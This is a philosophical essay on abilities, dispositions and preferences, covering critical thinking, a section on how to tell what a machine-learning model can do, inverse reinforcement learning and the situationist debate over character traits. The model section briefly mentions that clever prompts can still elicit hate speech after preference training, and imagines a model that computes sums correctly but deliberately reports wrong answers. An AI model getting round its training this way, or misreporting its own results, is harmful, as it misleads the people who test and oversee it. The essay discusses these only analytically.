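The prompts separate the components because each one supplies something the reader may have lacked. If a reader responds well as soon as someone points to the passage, she had probably not noticed the problem. If she sees nothing worth pursuing there but reasons well when asked directly, she lacked the inclination. If she cannot reason well even then, she lacked the ability. Failures to notice were the most common, which would surprise anyone who thinks people reason badly because they are lazy or stupid.

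The method probably underestimates how much people overlook, since a reader asked to mark flaws already knows there are some. On the other hand, people may be more alert to a mistake in their own plans, which could harm them, than to a mistake by a character in a story.

Norris collected similar findings. Ellen Markman found in 1979 that children often miss inconsistencies in a text but can recognise them when a teacher asks certain questions. In earlier work by Perkins, people who had considered only one or two sides of an issue could usually produce four factors on each of three sides when told to. Norris and a colleague gave high-school students an essay test of critical thinking, with hints such as "think about the meaning of the words used". They designed the hints to help only students who already knew how to think critically, and students given the hints scored nearly twice as high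 as a control group.

This is good evidence that the students had more ability than they had been using, but it does not show why they had not used it. A hint about the meaning of words may remind a student to do something she had forgotten, or it may persuade her that the examiner cares about it. Researchers can distinguish a lack of sensitivity from a lack of inclination only by using prompts that have one of these effects without the other, as the graded prompts were meant to.

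Researchers can also separate skill from disposition by measuring both and checking whether they correlate. In *The Disposition Toward Critical Thinking*, Facione found that, for practical purposes, the expected correlations between skill at thinking and motivation to think were absent. This counts against what he described as a common assumption, that people who are skilled at thinking are also motivated to do it, which would mean that a school could produce the motivation just by teaching the skill. His finding fits the claim in *Intelligence in the Wild* that dispositions help to explain intellectual performance beyond what aptitude explains, because a disposition that always accompanied aptitude could add nothing to the prediction.

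The finding needs some caution because Facione measured the disposition with a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements about themselves, and people are not very accurate about their own conduct. Two closely related things will correlate weakly if a researcher measures one of them badly. Ennis adds that people can often feign a disposition when they can see what a test is for, which is much harder to do with a skill.

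Some evidence does not depend on self-reports. Ennis describes a study in which K. T. Taube analysed an essay test alongside separate tests of abilities and dispositions, using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which scores vary together. The essay test measured both a disposition and an ability. Norris and his colleague likewise concluded that multiple-choice tests measure ability, while open-ended tests partly measure whether students think to use it. This makes sense because a multiple-choice question lists alternatives that a careful thinker would otherwise have to come up with herself.

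### Two colleagues with the same record

Suppose that Helen and Clare work in the same office, and that each of them comforts an upset colleague successfully on 13.5 per cent of the occasions that call for it. Helen notices 30 per cent of these occasions, is inclined to help on 50 per cent and is able to help on 90 per cent. Clare notices 90 per cent, is inclined to help on 50 per cent and is able to help on only 30 per cent, because she tends to say the wrong thing. Their rates of success are:

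*Helen: 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.135*

*Clare: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.135*

Multiplying the figures assumes that they are independent. For example, it assumes that Helen is no more inclined or able to help on the occasions she notices than on those she misses.

An observer who counted only successes could watch the two women for years and see no difference. But their manager could easily tell them apart by supplying what one or the other lacks.

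| What the manager does | Helen succeeds | Clare succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Points out that a colleague is upset | 45% | 15% |
| Points it out and gets her to try to help | 90% | 30% |
| Only teaches her what to say, so that she is always able to help | 15% | 45% |

Pointing out the colleague removes the need to notice, which triples Helen's rate but hardly affects Clare's. Teaching greatly raises Clare's rate but hardly affects Helen's. Helen would therefore benefit mainly from a reminder, and Clare from a training course.

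The manager could also learn a lot without intervening if she recorded attempts as well as successes. Clare notices and is inclined to help on 45 per cent of occasions, so the manager would often see her pat someone's shoulder and make things worse. Helen tries to help on only 15 per cent, and nearly always does it well. More than a third of Clare's failures are botched attempts, compared with fewer than one in fifty of Helen's.

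The calculation becomes less reliable if the figures are not independent. Helen may notice only obvious distress, which is also the easiest to relieve. Suppose she would succeed in 90 per cent of the cases she notices, which are 30 per cent of the total, but only 40 per cent of the rest. Her unprompted record would be the same as before. If the manager pointed out every case and got her to try, she would succeed in 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40, or 55 per cent. An observer who had seen only her unprompted attempts would have expected 90 per cent.

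Prompts can also create the inclination they are meant to measure. If Helen comforts someone because her manager asked her to, she has shown that she is able to do it and is willing to please her manager, but not that she would do it on her own. The difference between the second and third rows therefore indicates how often each woman sees that someone is upset and does nothing until somebody tells her to.

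### A success, a failure and a refusal

Norris thinks that when someone does well without prompting, we can often legitimately conclude that she has both the ability and the disposition to use it. He calls this combination a spontaneous ability, and contrasts it with a stimulated ability, which a person uses only when prompted. He adds that the task must not lead her to the answer. In a test he devised with a colleague, students imagine exploring the planet Zed in search of living creatures. In a river they find brownish objects that look like pieces of large eggshells. They are asked only what they are thinking and what they plan to do, so a student who writes that the objects might be rock has thought of an alternative without prompting.

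A single success is stronger evidence of ability when it is less likely to happen by luck. If a good darts player hits the bull's-eye once in two throws and a beginner once in fifty, one hit multiplies by 25 the odds that the thrower is good. If the task is to tell two cards apart, and a guesser would be right half the time, one correct answer at most doubles the odds that the person can tell them apart. A single success is usually even weaker evidence of a disposition, since someone who seldom acts this way will still sometimes do so, and may do it for an unrelated reason.

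A failure is more ambiguous. One student wrote that the eggshell showed that something had hatched in the water. She may have been unable to think of another explanation, she may have been able to but not thought to try, or she may have thought of one and not bothered to write it down. Norris proposes interviewing such students, starting with questions that give as little help as possible. The interviewer first asks the student to reread the passage and say whether anything else comes to mind. If she now suggests hardened bubbles of lava, she had the ability all along. If not, he asks why she thinks the object is an eggshell, and only then asks directly for other explanations.

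If she still has nothing to suggest when asked outright, that is much stronger evidence that she lacks the ability than her first answer was. In the office, likewise, when the manager gets each woman to try to help, Clare fails 70 per cent of the time and Helen 10 per cent, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the manager is dealing with Clare by seven. On an ordinary occasion, when nobody prompts them, the two women are equally likely to fail to act.

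A person who refuses a request, unlike one who merely fails to act on it, has evidently noticed it. Her refusal is therefore some evidence that she is not inclined to comply, at least with this request from this person, but it shows very little about whether she could. A man who declines to sing at a party may have a fine voice or none, and people who know they would fail have an extra motive to refuse. In John Locke's example, someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a friend he has longed to see, and locks the door. When the man wakes, he would sincerely say that he prefers to stay, although he could not leave if he wanted to.

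An observer can also easily read too much about an agent's character into a refusal. A surgeon who refuses to perform an operation may object to it on principle or may object to the fee. To find out which, the observer must change either the operation or the fee and see whether she still refuses. Neither the refusal nor this test shows how well she would operate.

### What a machine-learning model can do

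Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin use the philosophy of ability to explain what it means for a machine-learning model to be able to do something. A model's output depends on what they call background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and how the software chooses each word from the probabilities the model assigns. Harding and Sharadin think that researchers tacitly count a model as able to do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some background conditions. This standard rightly allows for abilities that a badly worded prompt fails to bring out.

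It also counts coincidences as abilities. In Harding and Sharadin's human example, Kevin correctly sorts a collection of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He may have memorised the label of every vase, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where only the forgeries are worn. Similarly, a model told to answer 57 to every question will correctly answer a request for the sum of 23 and 34 without doing the addition.

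They therefore add a condition, which plays the part of trying in the older analyses. Slightly reworded, their account is:

*Model M is able to A if and only if there are some background conditions in which this reliably holds across the tasks that call for A: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at A, then M succeeds at A.*

Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at a task, without claiming that models literally try. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If the user replaces 23 with 24, a model that is adding will change its answer, but one that is following the instruction to output 57 will not. If they write "plus" instead of "+", a model that is adding will give the same answer, but one that is picking a random number between 50 and 60 probably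 won't.

The tester has to choose changes that can rule out particular rival explanations. A model that multiplied the two numbers would also respond to the 24 and ignore the "plus". To rule this out, he could ask for 24 plus 33, which leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product from 782 to 792. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues used the same strategy on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote pairs of sentences that shared most of their words although neither followed from the other. The model's performance fell because it had been relying on shared words and similar shortcuts.

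The test allows for attempts that fail. A model whose answers were always one too high would count as directed at addition but unable to add. To assess an ability, Harding and Sharadin would discard the outputs that were not attempts and ask how often the rest succeeded. They warn against drawing firm conclusions when few attempts are left. If a model attempted only five sums out of a thousand and got all five right, the conditional would have held every time, but five attempts would be very little evidence for it.

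This separates ability from inclination, much as the graded prompts do. Worked examples in a prompt help get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason in steps makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. Models also produce hate speech far less often after developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the ability in place and changes how often the model tries, since a cleverly worded prompt can still elicit hate speech. A separate filter that blocks all hate speech masks the model's ability, though the model and filter together lack it.

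Behaviour alone does not always show whether a model that got a poor result tried and failed. A model that worked out every sum correctly and then reported a number one higher would give the same answers as a model that added badly. A different prompt might reveal the difference, but Harding and Sharadin accept that a tester may have to look inside the model, because behavioural evidence does not settle which explanation is best.

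Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model trained so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried. On their account it would then have the ability, although most people would probably say that the training had removed it. The model is then like Lehrer's man with the red sweets. Harding and Sharadin suggest that they could use the repair for the nervous dancer and ask whether the model would produce hate speech by trying to do something else that it might well do, such as writing dialogue for a bigoted character in a play.

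## Whether choices reveal values

When someone turns down an opportunity she knew about and could have taken, her choice seems to show what she values. If a nurse refuses a better-paid job in another city, her colleagues may conclude that she values her friends more than money. They infer this from a single choice, although choosing, preferring, desiring and valuing are different things.

Choosing means taking one option when others seem open. Preferring one option to another means ranking it higher, and a nurse can rank jobs that nobody has offered her. A desire need not involve any comparison. She may want a higher salary and also to stay near her friends, even if she cannot have both. Valuing is harder to define, because people can want things they do not value.

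### Wanting to want something

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, discuss theories that explain value by the attitudes people are disposed to take. On Lewis's version, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He therefore has to explain what the attitude of valuing is, and his answer is:

*S values x if and only if S desires to desire x.*

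Lewis's example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes he were rid of the craving. He desires the drug without desiring to desire it, so he does not value it. If he feels no desire for an ordinary sober evening but wishes he did, he values sobriety. If he still takes the drug every night, someone who inferred his values from his choices would wrongly conclude that he values the drug and not sobriety.

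The philosopher Owen Flanagan, once an addict, recalls in *What is it like to be an addict* that he sincerely told himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he wanted not to use, and then used "again and again".

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu are more sceptical. According to Stephen Kershnar's summary on the University at Buffalo page *Savulescu and Foddy*, they regard addictive desires as merely strong, regular appetites, and think we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. An addict who says he wants to stop might only be trying to placate his family. Holton and Berridge (2014) take a position between the view that addicts are compelled and the view that they simply choose. They argue that once addiction begins, the desire for the drug "takes on a life of its own". If so, the strength of the craving is poor evidence of what the addict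 values. But they also argue that people may be able to control what they do about a craving even if they cannot control the brain system behind it, so taking the drug may still be a choice.

Depression is a harder case for Lewis. Smith discusses Michael Stocker's observation that a person in despair may see "all the good to be won or saved" and have no desire to pursue it. If she wishes she cared, Lewis can say that she still values these things. If she is too exhausted even to wish that, he has to say that she has stopped valuing them, though she may still judge them worth pursuing. Smith instead connects motivation with this judgement, suggesting that someone who judges an act desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. An observer who sees only that she stays in bed cannot tell whether she has stopped caring or still judges these things good.

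### Preference as a pattern of choice

Economists usually try to infer preferences, which seem closer to choices than values are. In 1938 Paul Samuelson showed that the standard theory of consumer demand needed only a simple restriction on choices. The restriction, quoted in Guala's *Preferences*, is that someone who "selects batch one over batch two" does not at the same time select two over one. A shopper who takes apples when she could have had pears must not also take pears when she could have had apples. Revealed preference theory grew out of this work. On its most radical reading, preferring apples to pears is just choosing between them in this pattern, though historians dispute whether Samuelson believed this.

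Samuelson's approach assumed that consumers have perfect information about their options. Guala shows what goes wrong when they don't, using the example of two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. The last row of the table gives what each man would presumably do if he learned that both restaurants were open.

| | Tony | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant he prefers | Pizza Vesuvio | Pizza Bella Napoli |
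| What he believes | Vesuvio is closed tonight | both are open |
| Where he goes | Bella Napoli | Bella Napoli |
| Where he would go if he knew both were open | Vesuvio | Bella Napoli |

Tony's choice alone reveals neither his preference nor his beliefs. An observer who knew his beliefs could work out his preference, and one who knew his preference could work out something about his beliefs. Chisholm and Geach raised the same difficulty for definitions of belief, and Guala credits Alex Rosenberg, Daniel Hausman and others with applying it to economics. Hausman concludes that preferences are mental rankings, which explain choices only together with beliefs.

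In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) also defend the view that preferences are real mental states. Their main opponents, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, hold that two economic theories are equivalent if they imply the same choices. Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists have only pots and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to use only choices as evidence when they could also use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains.

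The comparison with archaeology shows that a theory can be about more than its evidence, but not that any particular choice has a mental ranking behind it. Whether one does depends on whether such rankings explain choices better than the alternatives do. They help explain the choices of the two diners, for example.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists need to mention beliefs only when they describe a person's options. If Tony thinks Vesuvio is closed, an economist should model him as choosing between Bella Napoli and, say, staying at home, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks Vesuvio. Thoma calls this concession a limited mentalism and argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, she also opposes the common view that decision theory must explain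 choices by mental states. Her reply is coherent, but an observer must still find out what Tony believes to tell which choice Tony made.

Another objection is that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that belong to it, much as Buss and Craik's counts of dominant acts could not explain why someone gave a command. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we explain events by showing that many of them fit a few general patterns, and revealed preferences can do this for choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is not persuaded by the recent defences and finds the theory's survival surprising.

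### Preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs

Guala, who rejects both sides' views, takes a preference to be a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. He holds that the causal basis of this disposition can vary. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he remembered the illness and decided against it. By the third, refusing had become a habit. Guala thinks we can correctly say that Tony had the same preference throughout, although a different process led to each refusal.

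The basis need not even be psychological. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates as follows:

*First member: Smith, Jones, Brown*

*Second member: Brown, Smith, Jones*

*Third member: Jones, Brown, Smith*

If the three committee members vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The voting rule makes the committee's preferences circular even though no member's are. Guala also ascribes preferences to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when experimenters give them electric shocks.

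This account makes preferences easier to detect, but it also makes them more distinct from values. A crab presumably has no desires about its own desires, so by Lewis's definition it values nothing, even if it strongly prefers one shell to another.

Economists commonly test for a preference by changing the costs and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Guala notes that a cocaine habit could not be analysed this way if the user bought the same amount at any price, though even addicts rarely do. He adds that moral commitments can make behaviour similarly unresponsive, since someone may deal honestly whatever the bribe. If an honest official and an unwilling addict both ignored every change in price, their choices would be equally rigid, though presumably only the official values what he does.

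### Policies, rewards and planners

Computer scientists face a version of this problem when they try to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it observes. Most such programs assume that people choose the best option, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where the observer does not know how rational the person is.

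They describe an agent in terms of a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy, π, specifies what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the agent wants it. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes:

*p(R) = π*

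The observer has to infer p and R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that he already knows the entire policy. In the cashier's case, he would know her behaviour in the wide sense, including what she would do with the camera off or in any other shop.

Even so, he could not determine her reward function. Suppose she returns an overpayment. At least three combinations of reward and planner fit.

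| Agent | Reward for returning the money | Reward for keeping it | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | picks the action with the higher reward | returns it |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | picks the action with the lower reward | returns it |
| Follower of a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | returns it whatever the rewards are | returns it |

Switching off the camera would not help tell the three agents apart. If she would keep the money when unwatched, one can assign the 1 or −1 to keeping it in that situation and change the fixed rule to match, so that all three agents again act the same way. The same adjustment is possible in every other situation. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is short because one can choose a planner that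 ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Doubling all the cashier's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change how she ranks her options. The ambiguity in the table matters when someone tries to help her get what she wants. A machine that took her for the maximiser would remind her to return the money, whereas one that took her for the minimiser would help her keep it.

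The machine cannot avoid this risk by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if a machine chooses once between an action worth 1 and an action worth −1, the worst possible loss is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1. If it is more likely to choose one action, its expected loss is greater than 1 when the person wanted the other.

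### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the hypothesis. In the usual conversion to probabilities, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's initial probability, so one that needs 20 more bits than another starts out about a million times less likely.

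This preference for short programs does not let us distinguish an agent from one with the opposite values. If a planner and a reward fit the cashier's behaviour, putting a minus sign in front of both gives a pair that fits equally well. The second pair's program is longer by only the few symbols needed for the two signs.

The combinations in the table are also among the simplest available. If a planner and reward fit her policy, applying the planner to the reward reproduces that policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. All three agents in the table can be made by adding a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else", to a program for the policy, so they are close to the minimum.

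A realistic description of a person probably needs more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect her choices, and why the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over any pair people would find reasonable.

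They call this last claim a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, because nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. The argument about reversed twins is stronger, because it assumes only that the language can express a change of sign briefly.

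### What added assumptions do

One could object that the minimiser in the table is just the maximiser under a strange description. On Stalnaker's dispositional definition of desire, someone who reliably returns money wants to return it, whatever numbers a theorist assigns. This seems right, but it assumes that agents generally pursue what they want, which is part of what interpretationists mean by charity. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and conclude that observers cannot do without them.

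Excluding the minimiser also leaves more realistic disagreements unresolved. Suppose an addict books a place at a clinic a week in advance, but takes the drug when the evening comes. Perhaps he wants the drug most and booked the place to please his wife, or perhaps he wants to be sober and plans badly. The revealed preference approach assumes he chooses rationally, so it favours the first explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this assumption is often a good approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

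Suppose instead that the observer assumes the addict discounts delayed rewards hyperbolically, a common model of impatience. In a simple version, a reward r that is d days away has a present value of:

*r / (1 + d)*

Suppose the drug is worth 0.4 to him and a sober morning the next day 0.6, and he divides each value by one plus the number of days until the reward arrives. A week before the evening he could take the drug, it is worth 0.4/8, or 0.05, and the sober morning 0.6/9, or about 0.067, so he books the clinic. On the evening itself, the drug is worth 0.4 and the sober morning only 0.6/2, or 0.3, so he takes the drug. An observer who accounts for this discounting can explain both actions with a single set of rewards in which sobriety ranks higher. Owain Evans and colleagues have written programs that infer preferences together with biases of this kind.

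Other assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. Many programs assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose what they want most but sometimes slip. In the standard model:

*P(drug) / P(sober) = exp(β × (R(drug) − R(sober)))*

Here β measures how closely the person's choices follow his rewards. If he takes the drug on nine evenings out of ten, the ratio is 9, so β times the difference in reward must be about 2.2. The drug is then worth 1.1 more than sobriety if β is 2, or 0.55 more if β is 4, and it is worth more for any positive β. On this model, a person who nearly always makes the same mistake will therefore seem to want its result.

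People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. But in a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices in a betting problem were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer's judgment of the addict may therefore depend partly on the observer's own view of what is sensible to want.

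### What remains ambiguous

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) later showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, even when an observer assumes a particular planner and has unlimited data, several reward functions often fit equally well. They worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart with each of several kinds of evidence, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action.

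*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function *f* that turns a reward function into the behaviour an observer sees. The observer cannot distinguish two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, exactly when:

*f(R₁) = f(R₂)*

Partial identifiability analysis groups together reward functions that no amount of the same kind of evidence could tell apart. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to agents who, like the addict, do not discount the future at a constant rate.

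Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred reward function. If he only needs to know how best to achieve the agent's goals in a given setting, any reward function that makes the same actions best there will do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses this point to explain why many earlier researchers could ignore the ambiguity. It became a serious problem when they used a reward function inferred in one environment to choose actions in another.

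The cashier's forty returns could be explained by either a reward for giving customers what is theirs or a reward for staying out of trouble. A machine that helped her at the same till could use either reward, but its recommendations might differ between the two in a shop without cameras. Even an observer who had found the right reward would have to assume that she wanted the same things in the new shop as in the old.

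## Whether people are consistent enough to have traits

Anyone who predicts how the cashier will act in a new shop assumes that she has dispositions that carry over from the old one. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1920s, and many have found that how a person behaves in one situation poorly predicts how they will behave in another. Situationists conclude that broad traits such as honesty and compassion are rare, or even that nobody has them.

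The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes stability from consistency. Stability is acting the same way whenever a similar situation arises, as when someone eats moderately at every restaurant. Consistency is acting in line with a trait across different situations, such as restaurants, airports and parties. Situationists accept that behaviour is often stable but deny that it is consistent enough to justify describing people with words like "temperate".

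### Children who cheated in one test and not in another

In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the results of honesty tests they had given to thousands of American schoolchildren. The tests gave children opportunities to cheat, such as by copying answers or peeking when they were supposed to keep their eyes shut. Children who cheated in one test were only slightly more likely than the others to cheat in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23.

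Forty years later, Walter Mischel made a similar case about personality in general in his book *Personality and Assessment*. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, reports his claim that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in two situations, seldom exceed 0.30. Richard Nisbett raised the limit to 0.40 in 1980. Mischel complained in 1973 that readers had wrongly taken him to mean that people show no consistencies at all.

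### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based an experiment on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help. They asked forty students at Princeton Theological Seminary to go to another building and record a short talk, either on the parable or on jobs for seminary students. An assistant told some that they were late, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. In an alley on the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

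Darley and Batson give the percentages who offered help and the total number of helpers, sixteen. The numbers in each group can be calculated from these.

| What the assistant said | Students who offered help | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| They had a few minutes to spare | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| They should go right over | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| They were late | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The students had also answered questionnaires about whether they valued religion as a means to other things, as an end in itself, or as a search for meaning. Their answers did not predict who would help, but they were related to how the helpers behaved. Some helpers insisted on taking the man for coffee or telling him about Christ after he said he only needed to rest. Helpers with orthodox beliefs were more likely to do this, and those who saw religion as a search were less likely to, but the evidence is weak because there were only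 sixteen helpers.

The main result also depends on few people. If two more of the ten hurried students had stopped, 30 per cent of them would have helped instead of 10. The topic of the talk may also have made a difference. Of the students who were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson found that this difference was not statistically significant, but a study of forty people can easily miss a real effect of that size.

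It is also unclear why some students walked past the man. In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned him as possibly in need of help, but some had not seen him that way at the time. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so they may have been torn rather than callous.

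The first group seems not to have recognised that the occasion called for help, so a defender of traits could say that they were still inclined to help. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) considers a similar defence, that virtue is mainly a matter of seeing situations in the right way. He replies that the experiment counts against this too, because being late apparently stopped some students from seeing that anyone needed their help.

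### Coins, bystanders and electric shocks

A 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin seems to show that even finding a coin can affect whether people help a stranger. As callers left a phone booth in a shopping centre, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

In a 1969 experiment by Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin, people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake, whenever he answered a question wrongly. Despite the man's screams, 65 per cent of the volunteers went up to the maximum of 450 volts. When Milgram asked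 other people how far they would go, none said beyond 300 volts.

Later research has supported some of these findings better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dime study had replication problems, though many other studies have found that good moods make people more helpful. W. W. Norton gives the typical correlation between mood and helping as 0.26. The correlation implied by Isen and Levin's figures is about 0.85, which probably greatly exaggerates the effect. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's procedure, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and about 70 per cent of his participants were willing to go further.

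Bystanders also seem to help more in the street than in the laboratory. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues analysed 219 CCTV recordings of aggression in public places in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the incidents, but on average only about 4 of the 16 people present did so. An observer therefore could not count on any particular bystander to help, even though someone usually did.

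### What Harman and Doris conclude

The philosopher Gilbert Harman went further. In the abstract of his 1999 paper, reproduced by PhilArchive, he claims that there is no evidence that people have character traits in the relevant sense. He thinks people believe in traits because of the "fundamental attribution error", the mistake of overlooking someone's situation and explaining their conduct by their character. He also thinks that ascribing traits leads to much evil, so he recommends that we train ourselves to stop doing it.

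Steve Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that we have good reason to doubt that this error is common outside the laboratory. *Indispensability of Character* (2001) quotes Harman's claim that what a person will do in a situation is "pretty much what anyone else will do", apart from random variation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Milgram's results, since about a third of his volunteers refused to continue to the end. Harman could say the refusals were random, but he would need evidence that the same people might well have obeyed on another day.

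Doris denies only that many people have what he calls robust traits, which people display even in situations that discourage them. He allows that a few people may have such traits, and that people commonly have local traits, which are stable dispositions tied to a narrow kind of situation. For example, a person might be "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". Local traits can conflict, so a person may be reliably honest in one setting and reliably dishonest in another.

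The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Doris's later book, *Lack of Character*, objects that he never gives a satisfactory account of what counts as a situation. This is a serious gap. If a woman returns overpayments at work but keeps library books, she might have two local traits, one for work and one for libraries, or a single trait of being honest with people she can see. Only the second description predicts what she will do with a lost wallet when its owner is out of sight.

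Doris also warns against relying on character to resist temptation. Suppose a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Someone who trusts his own character may accept, but Doris advises refusing, because after some wine you may be unfaithful even if you sincerely believe in fidelity. You can follow this advice and still believe that people have traits, since a faithful person might refuse for the same reason.

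### Whether the experiments tested compassion

A compassionate person need not help in every situation. She may have an injured child in the car, for example. Harman and Doris are troubled that trivial things seem to make so much difference. In *Can People Be Virtuous?*, by Alfano and Montmarquet, Alfano lists what people ordinarily assume about virtues, including that a generous person is typically unaffected by features of a situation that are not reasons for or against giving. Finding a dime is no reason to pick up a stranger's papers. Being late when someone is waiting is at least some reason not to stop, so the seminarian study is less clear evidence against compassion as a trait than the dime study would be if it were reliable.

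In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental results but denies that they show there are no traits. He objects that the experimenters did not take account of how the participants saw the situation. A volunteer who believed that Milgram's experimenter would never allow real harm would not have thought he was hurting anyone. Sreenivasan also objects that some of the behaviour tested is only marginally relevant to the trait. Picking up papers, for instance, may have more to do with politeness than with compassion.

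The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver suggest that many participants failed to act because they feared embarrassment. Someone who runs into the next room may look foolish if the other person in the waiting room is right that nothing is wrong. This explains the participants' conduct by something in them, but it doesn't support the claim that they are compassionate. If fear of looking foolish can stop most people from helping someone who may be badly hurt, their compassion is at best weak.

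Aristotelians often reply that virtue has always been rare. Doris answers that if virtue is so rare, their theory loses much of its appeal as a guide to how ordinary people develop and behave.

### How much a correlation of 0.40 predicts

A correlation of 0.40 sounds low, but W. W. Norton argues that it is large enough to be useful. If a guesser would be right half the time, a standard conversion gives:

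*proportion of correct predictions = 0.5 + r/2*

A correlation of 0.40 therefore corresponds to 70 per cent correct predictions, which could save an employer a lot of money on training. Mischel's 0.30 gives 65 per cent, and the 0.23 from the honesty tests gives about 62.

Situations do not predict behaviour much better than traits do. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed the results of some famous experiments as correlations. Regardless of sign, the correlations were 0.39 between hurry and helping, 0.38 between the number of bystanders and helping, and 0.36 and 0.42 for two of Milgram's variations. A later review of social psychology put the typical effect of a situation at 0.21.

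This is a good answer to the claim that only situations matter, but a weaker one to Doris, whose conclusion does not depend on situations being powerful predictors by themselves. If a trait and a situation each predict conduct modestly, an observer who knows only the trait will still often be wrong about what someone will do next.

### Adding up many occasions

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is too small a sample of a person's behaviour. A sociable woman may be quiet one evening because she has a headache, but over a month such accidents tend to cancel out. Buss and Craik's counts of dominant acts relied on the same principle, which psychologists call aggregation.

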